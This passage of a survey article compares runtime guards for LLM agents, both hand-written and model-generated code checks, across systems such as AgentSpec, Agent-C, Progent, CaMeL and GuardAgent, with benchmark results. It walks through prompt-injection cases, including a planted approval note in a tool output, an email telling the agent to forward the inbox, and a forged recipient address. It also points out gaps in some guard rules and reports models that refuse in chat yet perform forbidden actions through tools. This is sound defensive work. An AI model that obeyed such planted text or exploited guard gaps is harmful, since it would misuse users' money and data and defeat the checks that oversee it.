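# Runtime guards for LLM agents: checking plans and actions with code, and how this compares with learned judges

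## What a runtime guard is and when it acts

A large language model (LLM) becomes an agent when software lets it take actions such as looking up a record, sending an email, issuing a refund, or running a command. A runtime guard is a component that inspects the actions an agent proposes and decides whether each may take effect. Operators need one because they usually give the model its policy, the rules the agent should obey, as a document in ordinary language, and models do not follow such documents reliably. Some guards, called code guards, decide by running a program that checks explicit conditions, without calling a model at the time of the decision. Others pass the proposed action to a learned judge, which is either a classifier trained for the job or a general LLM with a suitable prompt. The choice between them depends on which policies each can enforce, how often each is wrong, and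 how each one's interventions affect the agent's work.

### The agent loop

A run starts with a user's instruction. The model reads it together with descriptions of the available tools, and may write out a plan. It then emits a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, for example `transfer(to="Dana", amount=80)`. The host program around the model runs the function and adds the result, called the observation, to the text that the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the model outputs only text for the user, with no tool call. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) sets these steps out as formal rules. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) represents the whole run, or trajectory, as a chain of states linked by actions.

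To use the bank or the mail server, the model writes a request that the host carries out, so software can still refuse the request before it is executed. Many tools check little at this point. An airline's cancellation function may check that a reservation exists and then cancel it, even if the fare rules forbid it. In the workshop paper *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) ran a small model (gpt-4o-mini) on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. In 78% of the failures they observed, the database ended up wrong and no tool had raised an error.

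### An assistant with three rules

A convenient example comes from Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a preprint. An assistant sends email and moves money for one user, under three rules:

- It must never email personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- Its transfers to any one recipient must not exceed a fixed cap in a day.
- After the user revokes its access, it must send nothing further.

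To check rules like these in code, a programmer writes predicates. Reddy and colleagues define theirs as a function of three inputs with two possible outputs:

`g(tool_name, arguments, database_state) → {allow, reject}`

The function changes nothing and calls no model. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, also a preprint, add the history of the run to the inputs, since many rules depend on what came before. If the recorded state includes a log of earlier events, the two definitions come to much the same thing. Written this way, the assistant's rules look roughly like this:

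```
daily cap       allow if paid_today[recipient] + amount <= cap
revocation      allow if not access_revoked
personal data   allow if recipient in approved_list
                      or not contains_personal_data(body)
```

Suppose the cap is $500 and the assistant has already paid Dana $450 today. Another $80 would bring the total to $530, so the first predicate rejects the call without having to interpret any language. Ray specifies that a trusted clock must supply the date, because an agent that supplied its own could reset the daily total by changing it. The revocation rule needs only one stored bit if the user revokes permission by pressing a button. If the user instead types "I'd rather you left my email alone from now on", a person or program must interpret that sentence as a revocation before the bit can change. Rules of this kind are state-decidable, meaning that a program can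 compute a violation from the call's arguments and the recorded state.

The personal-data rule is different because code can check only part of it exactly. That part is a lookup in the approved list. The other part, `contains_personal_data`, looks like any other function, but nobody has an exact program for it. A pattern can catch an account number in the usual format, but it will not catch "the woman upstairs starts chemotherapy on Monday", which identifies a person and her illness without any telltale string. Ray therefore treats this predicate as one that only a fallible judge can evaluate.

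Existing filters for harmful text can't replace a runtime guard. A content filter looks for things like threats or instructions for making weapons, and the transfer to Dana contains nothing of the sort. The call is a violation because of what the ledger shows, and the same eighty-dollar transfer would have been fine that morning.

A model's good conduct in conversation also does not carry over to its tool calls. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six frontier models in six regulated domains, and each sometimes refused a harmful request in text while carrying out the forbidden action through a tool. There were 219 such cases even when the system prompt stressed safety. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), which used 2,304 prompts, likewise found that a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicts the safety of its tool calls.

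*PlanGuard* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measures this more directly, using plans for household robots. On test sets split evenly between safe and unsafe plans, two content-moderation models, Llama-Guard-4-12B and Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, classified 57% and 59% correctly, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. General-purpose models scored about 80%. The comparison somewhat favors the general-purpose models, because they received a prompt about the safety of plans while the moderation models ran with their own official prompts. But this difference more or less reflects the limitation of content filters, which are built to classify content rather than to judge the consequences of a plan.

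### One call through a guard

The guard that Sankar and colleagues describe would handle the $80 transfer as follows. The model emits the call in the ordinary format. The host intercepts it before the payment function runs and treats its contents as untrusted. An adapter takes a snapshot of the real account data and derives the facts that the rules need, here the total paid to Dana today and whether the revocation flag is set. The guard evaluates its predicates over those facts and rejects the call, so the payment function never runs. A $40 transfer fits under the cap, so the guard would log the payment as under way before releasing it, which prevents the assistant from repeating a one-off payment while its outcome is still unknown.

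The guard has to take its facts from the account data because text in the model's context may be false. In Sankar and colleagues' retail example, a tool output contains a planted note claiming that the customer has already approved an exchange, and the agent tries to bill the price difference to an attacker's gift card. The guard finds no record of a confirmation and no such card on the account, so it rejects the call.

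A designer must also decide what happens when the check itself breaks, for example because the ledger does not respond. Sankar and colleagues' guard fails closed, meaning that it denies permission when data is missing or malformed. Reddy and colleagues' gates fail open: if a gate crashes, the original call goes ahead, so that a bug in the guard does not stop legitimate work. For a payments assistant, failing closed looks safer, though an outage would then halt every transfer.

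### Before the plan, before the action, after the result

The check just described happens immediately before one action, but guards can also act earlier or later. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies and counts 15 that check a complete plan or workflow before anything runs, 8 that check actions during the run, and 6 that examine the trajectory afterwards.

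Checking a whole plan can expose a danger that no single step shows. Chen and colleagues give the example of a robot that turns on a burner and later puts napkins beside the stove, where each step is harmless alone. To test whether seeing the whole plan helps, they built 50 pairs of plans in which the unsafe version looks safe step by step. Their larger detector classified 56% of the plans correctly when it judged steps one at a time and 67% when it read the whole plan. The smaller detector improved only from 58% to 60%. However, the stepwise detector judged every step against the first image of the kitchen, in which the burner was still off. A guard that checks each action against the current state would detect the flame before the napkins arrived, so the experiment is evidence against checking steps without updating the state, and much weaker evidence against checking actions one by one.

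A plan check also requires the agent to have a plan before it acts, but many agents choose each call only after reading the last result. For example, the amount of a transfer may depend on an invoice that the agent has not yet opened. Checking each action just before it runs works in these cases, but the actions that will follow are not yet known.

Checks on the observation come too late to stop the action that produced it, which matters when that action cannot be undone, such as sending an email. They do catch calls that reported success but achieved nothing. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a computer's interface, argues that a check before the next action mostly catches these failures too, though one step late, because that action's preconditions describe the state the previous action should have left behind. No action follows the last one, so the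 system checks the final outcome separately. An observation can also bring in hostile instructions, like the planted note about the gift card, and a guard may scan for them. Finding one does not prove a violation because, as *StepGuard* (2026) points out, a run that contains a source of risk stays safe if the agent recognises it and handles it correctly.

### What the guard can answer

In the simplest cases, a guard either allows the call to run unchanged or blocks it. It may also replace the call with another. With $50 left under the cap, it could reduce Dana's $80 payment to $50, but paying part of a bill may be worse than not paying it, so the guard needs a way to check what the user would accept. Sankar and colleagues require a repaired call to satisfy the policy and pass a test that the edit preserves the user's intent. They have run this repair only on recorded denials, outside the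 live system.

A guard can also ask a person to decide. The permission function in *Agentao* (2026) returns allow, prompt or deny, and prompt leaves the decision to the user. This suits cases that the records don't settle, such as a first payment to a new recipient, as long as prompts are rare enough that the user still reads them.

Guards often return a reason with a block so that the agent can replan. In *OSGuard* (2026), the agent receives the guard's feedback and proposes a revised action from the same state. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) limits retries; once the agent has used them up, the guard permanently blocks the call and sends a person an alert with the full history. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) argue that the reason should include a compliant next step, because an agent that learns only that a call failed may keep proposing it. Their guard also checks the agent's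 declaration that it has finished, and rejects it while a required booking is still outstanding.

### Misses and false blocks

A guard can make a mistake by letting through a violating action (a miss) or by stopping a permitted one (a false block). The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 proposed calls.

| Invented counts | Guard blocks | Guard allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call violates the policy | 40 | 10 (misses) | 50 |
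| Call is permitted | 20 (false blocks) | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of violations that the guard stops, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of its blocks that are correct, 40 of 60, or 67%. The false-block rate is the share of permitted calls that it blocks, 20 of 950, or about 2%. A third of the blocks are mistakes despite this low rate, because violations are rare and even a small error rate on the many permitted calls produces a lot of wrong blocks. Recall can also mislead on its own, since a guard that blocked everything would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 5%.

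These errors are judged against the policy, and a program that runs exactly as written can still implement the policy incorrectly. Reddy and colleagues audited their gates one at a time and found that precision varied widely between two short deterministic functions in the same suite. The gate that checks whether a reservation is eligible for cancellation was right in all 161 of its blocks, while another gate had a precision of 5%.

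The two errors also have different consequences. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) observes that a false alarm before an action wastes a step, whereas the check exists to prevent a corrupted state. But if the blocked call was the only way to do the task, a false block makes the agent fail it.

### Older relatives

Computer security has had such mechanisms for decades. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider gave the name "execution monitoring" to mechanisms that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to violate a policy. Firewalls and the security kernels of operating systems are examples. One policy he describes forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. A monitor can enforce this policy with two states, "no file read" and "file read", by forbidding sending in the second. The assistant's third rule has the same form, with a revocation in place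 of the file read. Schneider also proved that such monitors can enforce only certain policies, a limit that also applies to guards for agents.

The other source of the idea is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, place a "shield" either before the learner, where it lists the safe actions, or after it, where it corrects a chosen action only if that action is unsafe. A car heading for a cliff must brake well before the edge, so the shield has to forbid any action that could make a crash unavoidable. To identify those actions, it needs at least a coarse model of how the world responds. *Follow the STARs* (2025) keeps the principle of interfering as little as possible, and Anand and colleagues apply shielding to agents that call tools. Ray points out that shields assume a finite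 model of the environment and a safety condition that a program can check without error, while an LLM agent's calls contain free text and unlimited values, and a rule like the one on personal data has no error-free check.

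## The case for rules written by people

Hand-written rules appeal to people who have to answer for what an agent does, because they can read a rule before the agent goes live and work out which calls it will stop. A rule gives the same answer for the same call in the same recorded state, so an auditor can replay a disputed decision. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) add in *Progent* that a check should hold however the agent's model reasons, even when an attacker has influenced it. For example, a sentence hidden in an email may cause a model to attempt a payment of 530, but a rule that limits payments to 500 will still block it.

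These checks are also fast. Wang and colleagues found that evaluating predicates took 1.1 milliseconds on average for a household robot and 2.8 milliseconds for an agent that writes and runs code, while the agents' runs took about 10 and 25 seconds respectively. They also note that organisations tolerate different risks. A hospital may insist that a person approves every change to a medication dose, while a research lab lets its agent adjust doses alone. With written rules, the hospital can add this requirement and the lab can leave it out without retraining a model.

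### A rule in AgentSpec

AgentSpec is a small language for such rules, which Wang and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Software Engineering in April 2026. Their introductory example is a user who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son and receives money regularly, so the transfer should go through without fuss. But the user may also have a new employee named Bob, and the agent could pick the wrong one. This rule covers the risk:

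```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check
    !is_to_family_member
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The first line names the rule, and the last line closes it. The `trigger` line makes AgentSpec evaluate the rule only when the agent is about to make a transfer. The `check` section contains a predicate, and the exclamation mark means "not", so the condition is true when the recipient is outside the family. The `enforce` section gives the response, which here is to pause the agent and ask the user. If the user approves, the transfer goes ahead. Otherwise, AgentSpec cancels it. For Bob, the son, the condition is false, so the user sees no prompt.

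AgentSpec's predicates describe what is dangerous, whereas those for the email and payments assistant described what was allowed. A rule fires only if all its predicates are true, so adding one makes the rule narrower. If the programmer added `amount_over_50` to the rule above, it would no longer fire on a $40 transfer to a stranger. To stop transfers that are either large or outside the family, the programmer writes two rules. An action goes ahead when no rule fires, so AgentSpec lets through any dangerous action that no rule covers.

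Besides asking the user, a rule can stop the run, carry out a predefined action, or identify the violated rule to the agent's model and prompt it to choose a corrective action. The last option calls a model, but only after the predicates have triggered the rule.

Wang and colleagues attached AgentSpec to LangChain, a widely used library for building agents, to intercept actions. LangChain runs the agent loop through a function named `iter_next_step`. AgentSpec hooks into this function before an action runs, after the action produces an observation, and when the agent declares the task finished. The hooks don't change the agent's own logic. Another library needs its own hooks at the matching places, and Wang and colleagues name the function in Microsoft's AutoGen where they would go.

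The rule is easy to read, but it doesn't define who counts as family. A programmer has to do that in an ordinary Python function, `is_to_family_member`. The function will accept both Bobs if it compares first names, but only the son if it compares account numbers, so an auditor who reads only the rule can't tell which recipients it allows.

### How Wang and colleagues tested their rules

The largest test used RedCode-Exec, a set of risky instructions for agents that run code, with 30 cases in each of 25 categories. One instruction asks the agent to add a destructive command to a file that the system runs at every login. Wang and colleagues wrote rules for each category. Their counts by category add up to 422 programs that the agent tried to run in the 750 cases, and the rules fired on 333 of them. In two categories, with 58 programs between them, no rule fired because the agent's code did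 not contain the fault that the instruction had asked for. Without those categories, the rate is 333 of 364, or 91%, which is probably the source of the "over 90%" in the paper's abstract.

Coverage was uneven, however. The rules caught all 30 programs with predictable cryptography but only 3 of 25 with side-channel leaks, which reveal a secret indirectly, for instance through a program's timing. Wang and colleagues inspected the 333 programs the rules caught and cleared 58 as harmless, including all 24 in the category for unsafe deserialization (rebuilding stored objects in a way that can run hidden code). By their judgment, about one alarm in six was false. The test included no ordinary coding tasks, so it doesn't measure how often the rules would interrupt normal work.

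The test on household robots did include safe tasks. Without the guard, the robot carried out 79% of the instructions that risked breaking something, 69% of those that risked property damage and 15% of those that risked an electric shock. With the guard, it carried out none in any of the ten hazard categories, although one of them, liquid spills, was already at 0% without it. The share of safe tasks that the robot completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, a loss of roughly one in thirteen of the safe tasks it could otherwise do.

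Wang and colleagues tested rules for self-driving cars in eight scenarios where the car would otherwise break a traffic law or get stuck, such as entering a junction on red or driving faster than 30 km/h in fog. With the rules in place, the car complied in every run. The rules adjust the driving software's settings as road conditions change, rather than only refusing actions. For instance, when the vehicle ahead is closer than 10 metres, one rule sets the following distance to 10 metres, the yielding distance to 15 and the overtaking distance to 20.

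All of these figures are weak evidence of how well hand-written rules handle dangers their writers had not seen. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules for the code agent and the robot from descriptions of the same risks they used to test them, and they took both the driving scenarios and the driving rules from an earlier project, FixDrive. Their discussion of validity mentions developing rules on a tenth of the risky cases and testing on the rest, but they describe such a split only for the rules that a language model wrote. The results on hand-written rules do show that people can express protections against known dangers in this language, and that the guard then applies them reliably.

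Some of the predicates are also crude. One rule for the code agent fires if a program requests a web address outside a permitted list and outputs the content. It checks the program's source text for both, without tracking how data moves. Wang and colleagues accept that tracking the data would be more accurate but consider their version a sufficient first safeguard. A program that assembles the address from pieces while it runs might well get past the rule.

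The robot's pouring rule allows it to pour only onto things on a list, such as houseplants. This rule handles 96 of the 250 hazardous cases, including pouring a mug of water over a laptop. It would also stop the robot from topping up a fish tank if nobody had put fish tanks on the list. When new situations arise that the lists don't cover, lists of permitted items tend to block safe actions, while lists of forbidden patterns tend to miss hazardous ones.

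### What a predicate can read

A guard needs much more information to evaluate some predicates than others. The table sorts predicates by the information they use, with examples for the assistant that sends email and moves money.

| What the predicate reads | Example | What the guard needs |
|---|---|---|
| The call's arguments | The amount is at most $300 | The call itself |
| Current records | The recipient is on the approved list | Access to the stored data |
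| Earlier actions | Today's transfers to Dana, with this one, total at most $500 | A reliable log of the run |
| Permissions | This task allows payments to Dana and nobody else | A policy for the user or the task |
| The origin of data | The account number came from the user | A label on every value |

A guard that checks only the arguments of each call can't enforce the $500 daily cap. With a limit of $300 per transfer, the assistant could pay Dana $300 in the morning and $250 in the afternoon, for a total of $550. Lowering the limit to $100 would still allow six transfers totaling $600, and it would block a single $400 payment that the policy allows. A predicate that reads the day's earlier transfers can add them to the new one and reject the $250 payment because the total exceeds $500. If the guard logs each payment before releasing it, as Sankar and colleagues' guard does, an agent can't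 get both payments through by issuing the two calls at once.

The log also has to record what actually happened, since an agent may claim to have done something it hasn't. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) studied this in a preprint, *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, using simulated procurement projects. The agent had to carry out each step once, in a permitted order, while the user cancelled some steps and asked about others. Their system marked a step as done only when it had a receipt for the work. They kept the model and the task rules fixed and varied how the record reached the agent.

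A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters handled 38% of the projects without error when it had only the conversation to work from. An accurate checklist in the prompt raised this to 55%, and a direct instruction at each turn raised it to 84%. It reached 98% when a gate also refused actions that contradicted the record. In one case, the agent noted that the checklist already marked a step as done, then repeated the step.

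This supports enforcing a record in code, but it only partly supports writing the rules by hand, because a language model compiled the project brief into the record's steps and another model call matched each request to a step. The advantage of refusing actions over giving instructions largely disappeared when the agent's model reasoned at length before each turn. Zhang and colleagues list AgentSpec among the systems that block actions without keeping such a record themselves. AgentSpec does pass the trajectory to its predicates, so a programmer who wanted the daily cap would have to calculate the total from the trajectory.

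### Rules about the order of calls

Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues describe in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, has a language made for rules about sequence. Take a shop whose agent must identify a customer before it looks up an order. In a test with this rule, an agent under another guard opened an order as soon as someone quoted its number, and disclosed the details. In logical notation, a slightly simplified version of Agent-C's rule is:

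`∀t [ call(t) = get_order(o) → ∃s < t ( call(s) = find_user ∧ output(s) = owner(o) ) ]`

Under this rule, the agent may look up an order *o* at time *t* only if it looked up a user at an earlier time *s* and that user owns the order. Checking ownership requires reading the shop's records. Without this check, a customer could identify herself correctly and then ask for somebody else's order.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the log of the run and passes the log and the rules to Z3, a solver that searches for values that make a set of logical conditions true. Z3 checks whether the run could continue from this point and still satisfy every rule. For example, a rule may require the agent to identify the customer before opening an order. If the agent tries to open the order first, no later step can satisfy that rule, so Z3 finds no solution and Agent-C rejects the call.

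Considering possible continuations matters for rules about future actions. Suppose an agent must close every file it opens. Agent-C allows the agent to open a file because the agent can still close it later. If the agent tries to finish with the file open, Agent-C ends the run with an error status but cannot close the file itself.

When Agent-C rejects a call, it has the model try again. If Agent-C runs the model itself, it can delete the call's text back to the tool's name and regenerate from there, with a penalty against repeating the same violation. Companies that offer models over the internet do not give this kind of access, so for those models Agent-C resends the whole prompt. If the retries run out, it issues a harmless call that only shows the model an error message.

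Kamath and colleagues tested the system on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark that Reddy and colleagues used. In the table, conformance is the share of runs without a policy violation. The last two columns give the share of tasks that the agent completed without a violation.

| Model and tasks | Conformance, no guard | Conformance, Agent-C | Completed, no guard | Completed, Agent-C |
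|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

On this measure, the guard doesn't reduce the number of completed tasks, and it helps the weaker model a great deal. But the measure counts a task as failed if the agent broke a rule, even if the customer got what they wanted, so we can't tell from it how many tasks the unguarded agent finished by breaking a rule and the guarded agent could not finish at all. Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 retail tasks in which a customer pushes for something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 5 of them without a guard and in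 none with Agent-C.

Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C releases keeps the run compliant with the rules as written, so the column of 100% scores is expected as long as those rules match the shop's policy. One of the printed rules doesn't quite match it. The policy permits refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The rule accepts a refund if the method matches the original or if its identifier contains the text "gift_card". It doesn't check that the card exists on the customer's account, which is the check that stopped the attacker's gift card in Sankar and colleagues' example. Unless the refund tool or another rule makes that check, an invented identifier containing that text would pass. Anyone can find the gap by reading a single line, which is an advantage of written rules, but Kamath and colleagues present that line as a faithful translation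 of the policy.

Their experiments also provide an outside test of AgentSpec. They wrote the same policies as AgentSpec rules and ran them with three open models. Average conformance was 82%, compared with 38% for no guard and 74% for DynaGuard, a learned judge with 8 billion parameters. AgentSpec failed, for example, to enforce the restrictions on cancelling flights. Kamath and colleagues say that guards of this type cannot express conditions on the tools' stored data, but AgentSpec's predicates are ordinary Python functions, so one could in principle query the airline's database. Part of AgentSpec's shortfall may therefore come from how the developers of a competing system wrote the rules. In one setting, airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, the agent completed slightly more tasks within the policy under AgentSpec (38.7%) than under Agent-C (35.8%).

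The guards made the runs longer. With Qwen3-32B, runs on ordinary tasks averaged 333 seconds without a guard, 409 with AgentSpec and 480 with Agent-C. If AgentSpec's predicates took milliseconds here as well, nearly all of its extra 76 seconds must have come from what the agent did after a block, such as trying another call.

### Permissions for one task

The daily cap applies whatever the user has asked for. Rules tailored to a task can be much tighter. An assistant summarising unread email does not need to send email or move money, and if it lacks permission to do either, an attacker who takes control of it gains little. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege, and Shi and colleagues built their system, Progent, around it.

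A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to a tool based on their arguments. For the payment to Dana, a rule might allow `transfer` when the recipient is Dana and the amount is at most $80. Progent checks the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that matches neither. A forgotten rule causes a false block in Progent, but a miss in AgentSpec. If an email tells the assistant to pay Eve, no rule allows the call, so Progent blocks it and sends the agent an explanation with a reminder of the user's original task.

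A task may require permissions that nobody could foresee at the start. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user tells the agent to follow the instructions in Alice's latest email. At first the agent needs permission only to find that email. The email is a to-do list that includes sending a summary of recent messages to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent now needs permission to read other messages and post to Slack. One of those messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Following it would also require more permissions, and the agent finds it in an email, just as it found the legitimate request.

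Progent separates changes that remove permissions from changes that add them. Write A(P) for the set of all calls that a policy P allows. Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only if

`A(P′) ⊆ A(P)`

meaning that the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked. To test this, it has Z3 search for a call that P′ allows and P doesn't. If the search finds one, the change needs approval, from a person or from a setting that the user has chosen in advance. Restricting Slack messages to the user's own account goes through automatically, while permission to send email to strangers does not. In the tests, 6% of the changes needed approval.

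Shi and colleagues measured how often planted instructions succeeded against an agent running on GPT-4o. The rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark with banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents. The set-up granted every request for more permissions, as a careless user might. They report that the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before, with at most a marginal reduction with other models.

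Most of this evidence concerns permissions that a program checks, and little of it concerns rules that people wrote. Progent accepts hand-written rules that apply to every task and take precedence over other rules. But nobody can write a policy by hand for each request, so a language model wrote the task-specific ones. The attacks that still succeeded on ASB mostly used tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate tools. When Shi and colleagues wrote rules for that benchmark by hand, the attack success rate fell to 0%, because they knew which tools to trust.

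Human review of every policy also brought the rate on AgentDojo down to 0%. For that test, Shi and colleagues assumed an ideal reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never leave the recipients of money unrestricted and would always refuse to add a malicious address. A tired reviewer may do worse. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that writing these by hand is error-prone even with Progent's tools for finding type errors and overlapping conditions.

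Permissions also cannot stop an attack that stays within them. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo tasks in which planted text steers the agent towards a particular hotel. An agent booking a trip needs permission to book hotels, and the attacker's hotel is a valid choice.

### Where the data came from

A policy that allows payments to Dana does not protect her money if the account number comes from a forged invoice. The name and amount are right, so the call looks legitimate. To catch the fraud, the guard has to check where the account number came from.

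CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, tracks where an agent's data comes from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that extends the system, describes how it works. CaMeL uses two language models. The "privileged" model sees the user's request and writes the complete plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python before it sees any outside text. The "quarantined" model, which has no access to tools, extracts items from untrusted material such as emails. An interpreter runs the plan and attaches to each value a record of its sources and of who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the arguments and their records, then allows or denies the call.

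In one of Nikolaou and colleagues' examples, the plan reads the messages in a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and sends Bob a note about a meeting at three. An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a step to the plan, because the privileged model never reads the post. The attacker can still post a false address for Bob, but the interpreter records that the address came from the channel, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient blocks the message.

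The same policy also blocks the message when the address is correct, because a label records only where a value came from, not whether it is correct. Rules of this kind therefore stop some tasks that the user wants done. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to follow instructions in external documentation, which conservative data-flow rules can prevent.

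Labels also spread. In Nikolaou and colleagues' scheme, a value computed from several others takes the label of the least trusted one. An ordinary agent reads everything into one long context, so a single untrusted email could mark everything the model writes afterwards as untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the end point "label explosion", where every value carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the two-model design avoids much of this by keeping untrusted text out of the planner's context.

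Rule writers can choose how strict to be. FIDES, a system in the same family, gives the planner's context two labels, one for how confidential the data is and one for how far it can be trusted (*SPA*, 2026). *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced FIDES, tested two basic rules. The first allows an action with consequences only if no untrusted data has influenced the decision to take it. The second allows a message only if all its recipients may read the contents and it contains no untrusted link. A permissive policy requires the call to satisfy either rule, and a restrictive policy requires both. Suppose the user asks the agent to send a confidential report to an outside accountant who isn't authorized to read it, and the agent has read nothing untrusted. The permissive policy allows the message because it satisfies the first rule, while the restrictive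 policy blocks it because it fails the second.

It is hard to say how much such rules add to CaMeL's design. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compared CaMeL with its own system on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. Under both systems, every model resisted all 105 attacks even with the policies switched off. For CaMeL, this suggests that the protection came from separating the plan from the untrusted text. However, the attacks in this test try to redirect the agent. Rules on the origin of data should matter more against an attacker who leaves the plan alone and corrupts a value, as with the false address for Bob. Shi and colleagues also object that CaMeL makes the agent less useful and requires developers to change its internal architecture, whereas a permission check can sit between an existing agent and its tools.

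CaMeL writes its plan as a program before anything runs, so a guard can also check rules about the order of steps in advance. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, does this for teams that respond to computer attacks. Suppose that cutting a machine off from the network requires approval, and the agent's long plan analyses an alert and then isolates the machine without asking anyone. CaMeL would catch the problem only at the isolation step, after spending time and money on the analysis. CaMeLoT translates the plan into a diagram of states and transitions. A model checker, a program that explores every possible path through the diagram, then looks for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, CaMeLoT describes the path to the planner, which can add the missing approval and resubmit the plan.

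The diagram is a simplification, so CaMeLoT can block safe plans. It does not calculate how many times a loop will repeat and treats any number as possible, so it may reject a plan because of a path the program would never take. It also leaves conditions on concrete values to CaMeL's checks during the run. The cap on Dana's payments is one of these conditions when the amount depends on an invoice the agent has not yet opened.

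## The case for guard code written by a language model

Most organisations already have policies written for people, such as an airline's staff manual on refunds or a hospital's privacy policy on who may see which records. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, note that employees used to apply such documents themselves, or specialists coded them into customer-service software. Writing guards by hand repeats that coding for every new agent, and again whenever the policy or the tools change. Pasting the policy into the agent's prompt takes much less work, but models follow it unreliably. A third option is to have a language model translate the policy into code and use that code as the guard. If the translation is right, a programmer doesn't have to write each rule.

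If the model misreads a rule, however, the code will enforce the misreading on every call. The chances of catching this depend on when the model writes the code. If it writes the code during a run, it can fit the code to the exact action the agent proposes, but nobody can inspect the code before it allows or blocks that action. Writing the code before deployment leaves time for review and testing, but the code then has to handle actions that were unknown when it was written.

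### Writing code for one request

In *GuardAgent*, Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had a language model write the guard code during the run. They describe their work as the first study of guardrails for LLM agents. One of the agents they guarded answers clinical questions by querying ten hospital databases. The policy lists the databases and columns that physicians, nurses and general administrators may each read. A nurse might ask a question that requires both the medication database, which nurses may read, and the diagnosis database, which they may not.

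GuardAgent receives four texts: the policy, a description of the clinical agent, the nurse's question with her role, and a log of the agent's reasoning and proposed queries. It then searches its memory for the most similar past cases, measured by Levenshtein distance, the fewest single-character edits needed to turn one text into another. Each case is stored with the plan and code that handled it. For the hospital test, the memory started with one example that Xiang and colleagues had written by hand.

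A language model reads all this and writes a plan in four steps:

1. Identify what the policy controls, here access to databases by three roles.
2. Find the part that applies to this user, here the databases open to nurses.
3. Find in the log what the agent wants to read, here medication and diagnosis.
4. Compare the two lists in code, using a named program to run it.

The model then turns the plan into Python. Its prompt lists the functions it may call, such as `CheckAccess`, because without a list it tends to call functions that don't exist. GuardAgent runs the code, and if the code crashes, the model reads the error message and tries again, up to three times. The nurse isn't permitted to use the diagnosis database, so the code denies access and names that database as the reason.

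Xiang and colleagues gave the same case to a language model that judged it without code. The model added the diagnosis database to the nurse's permissions and allowed the query. In another case, it confused columns that share a name but belong to two databases, only one of which administrators may read. GuardAgent's code avoided this error by listing the columns separately for each database.

The final comparison is exact, but a model writes both lists that the code compares. If the model had copied "diagnosis" into the nurse's list, the code would have granted her access. GuardAgent also calls a model to write the plan and again to write the code for each decision, so it is slower than an ordinary code guard, and an auditor can read its code only after the decision.

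GuardAgent also depends on material that people prepare. When Xiang and colleagues removed the relevant functions and the code examples, accuracy on their hospital benchmark, EICU-AC, fell from 98.7% to 90.8%, mainly because some of the generated code didn't run. Every program had run at the first attempt with the functions and examples, but only about 91% did without them, rising to 94% after debugging. GPT-4 often made up for the loss by writing the missing functions itself. When its instructions didn't mention code, it still chose to write code in 68% of cases, although most of those programs didn't run. Wang and colleagues, who developed AgentSpec, object that GuardAgent needs manual work for each agent it protects.

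A second benchmark, Mind2Web-SC, tests a web-browsing agent under six rules, such as one that bars users without a driving licence from renting a car. With GPT-4, GuardAgent did clearly worse on the rule that limits searches for films, music and videos to users in certain countries than on the others. In the failures, the model had not connected a detailed query to this broad rule. Debugging can't fix that, because code that omits a rule may run without errors.

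### Writing a monitor for a robot's next step

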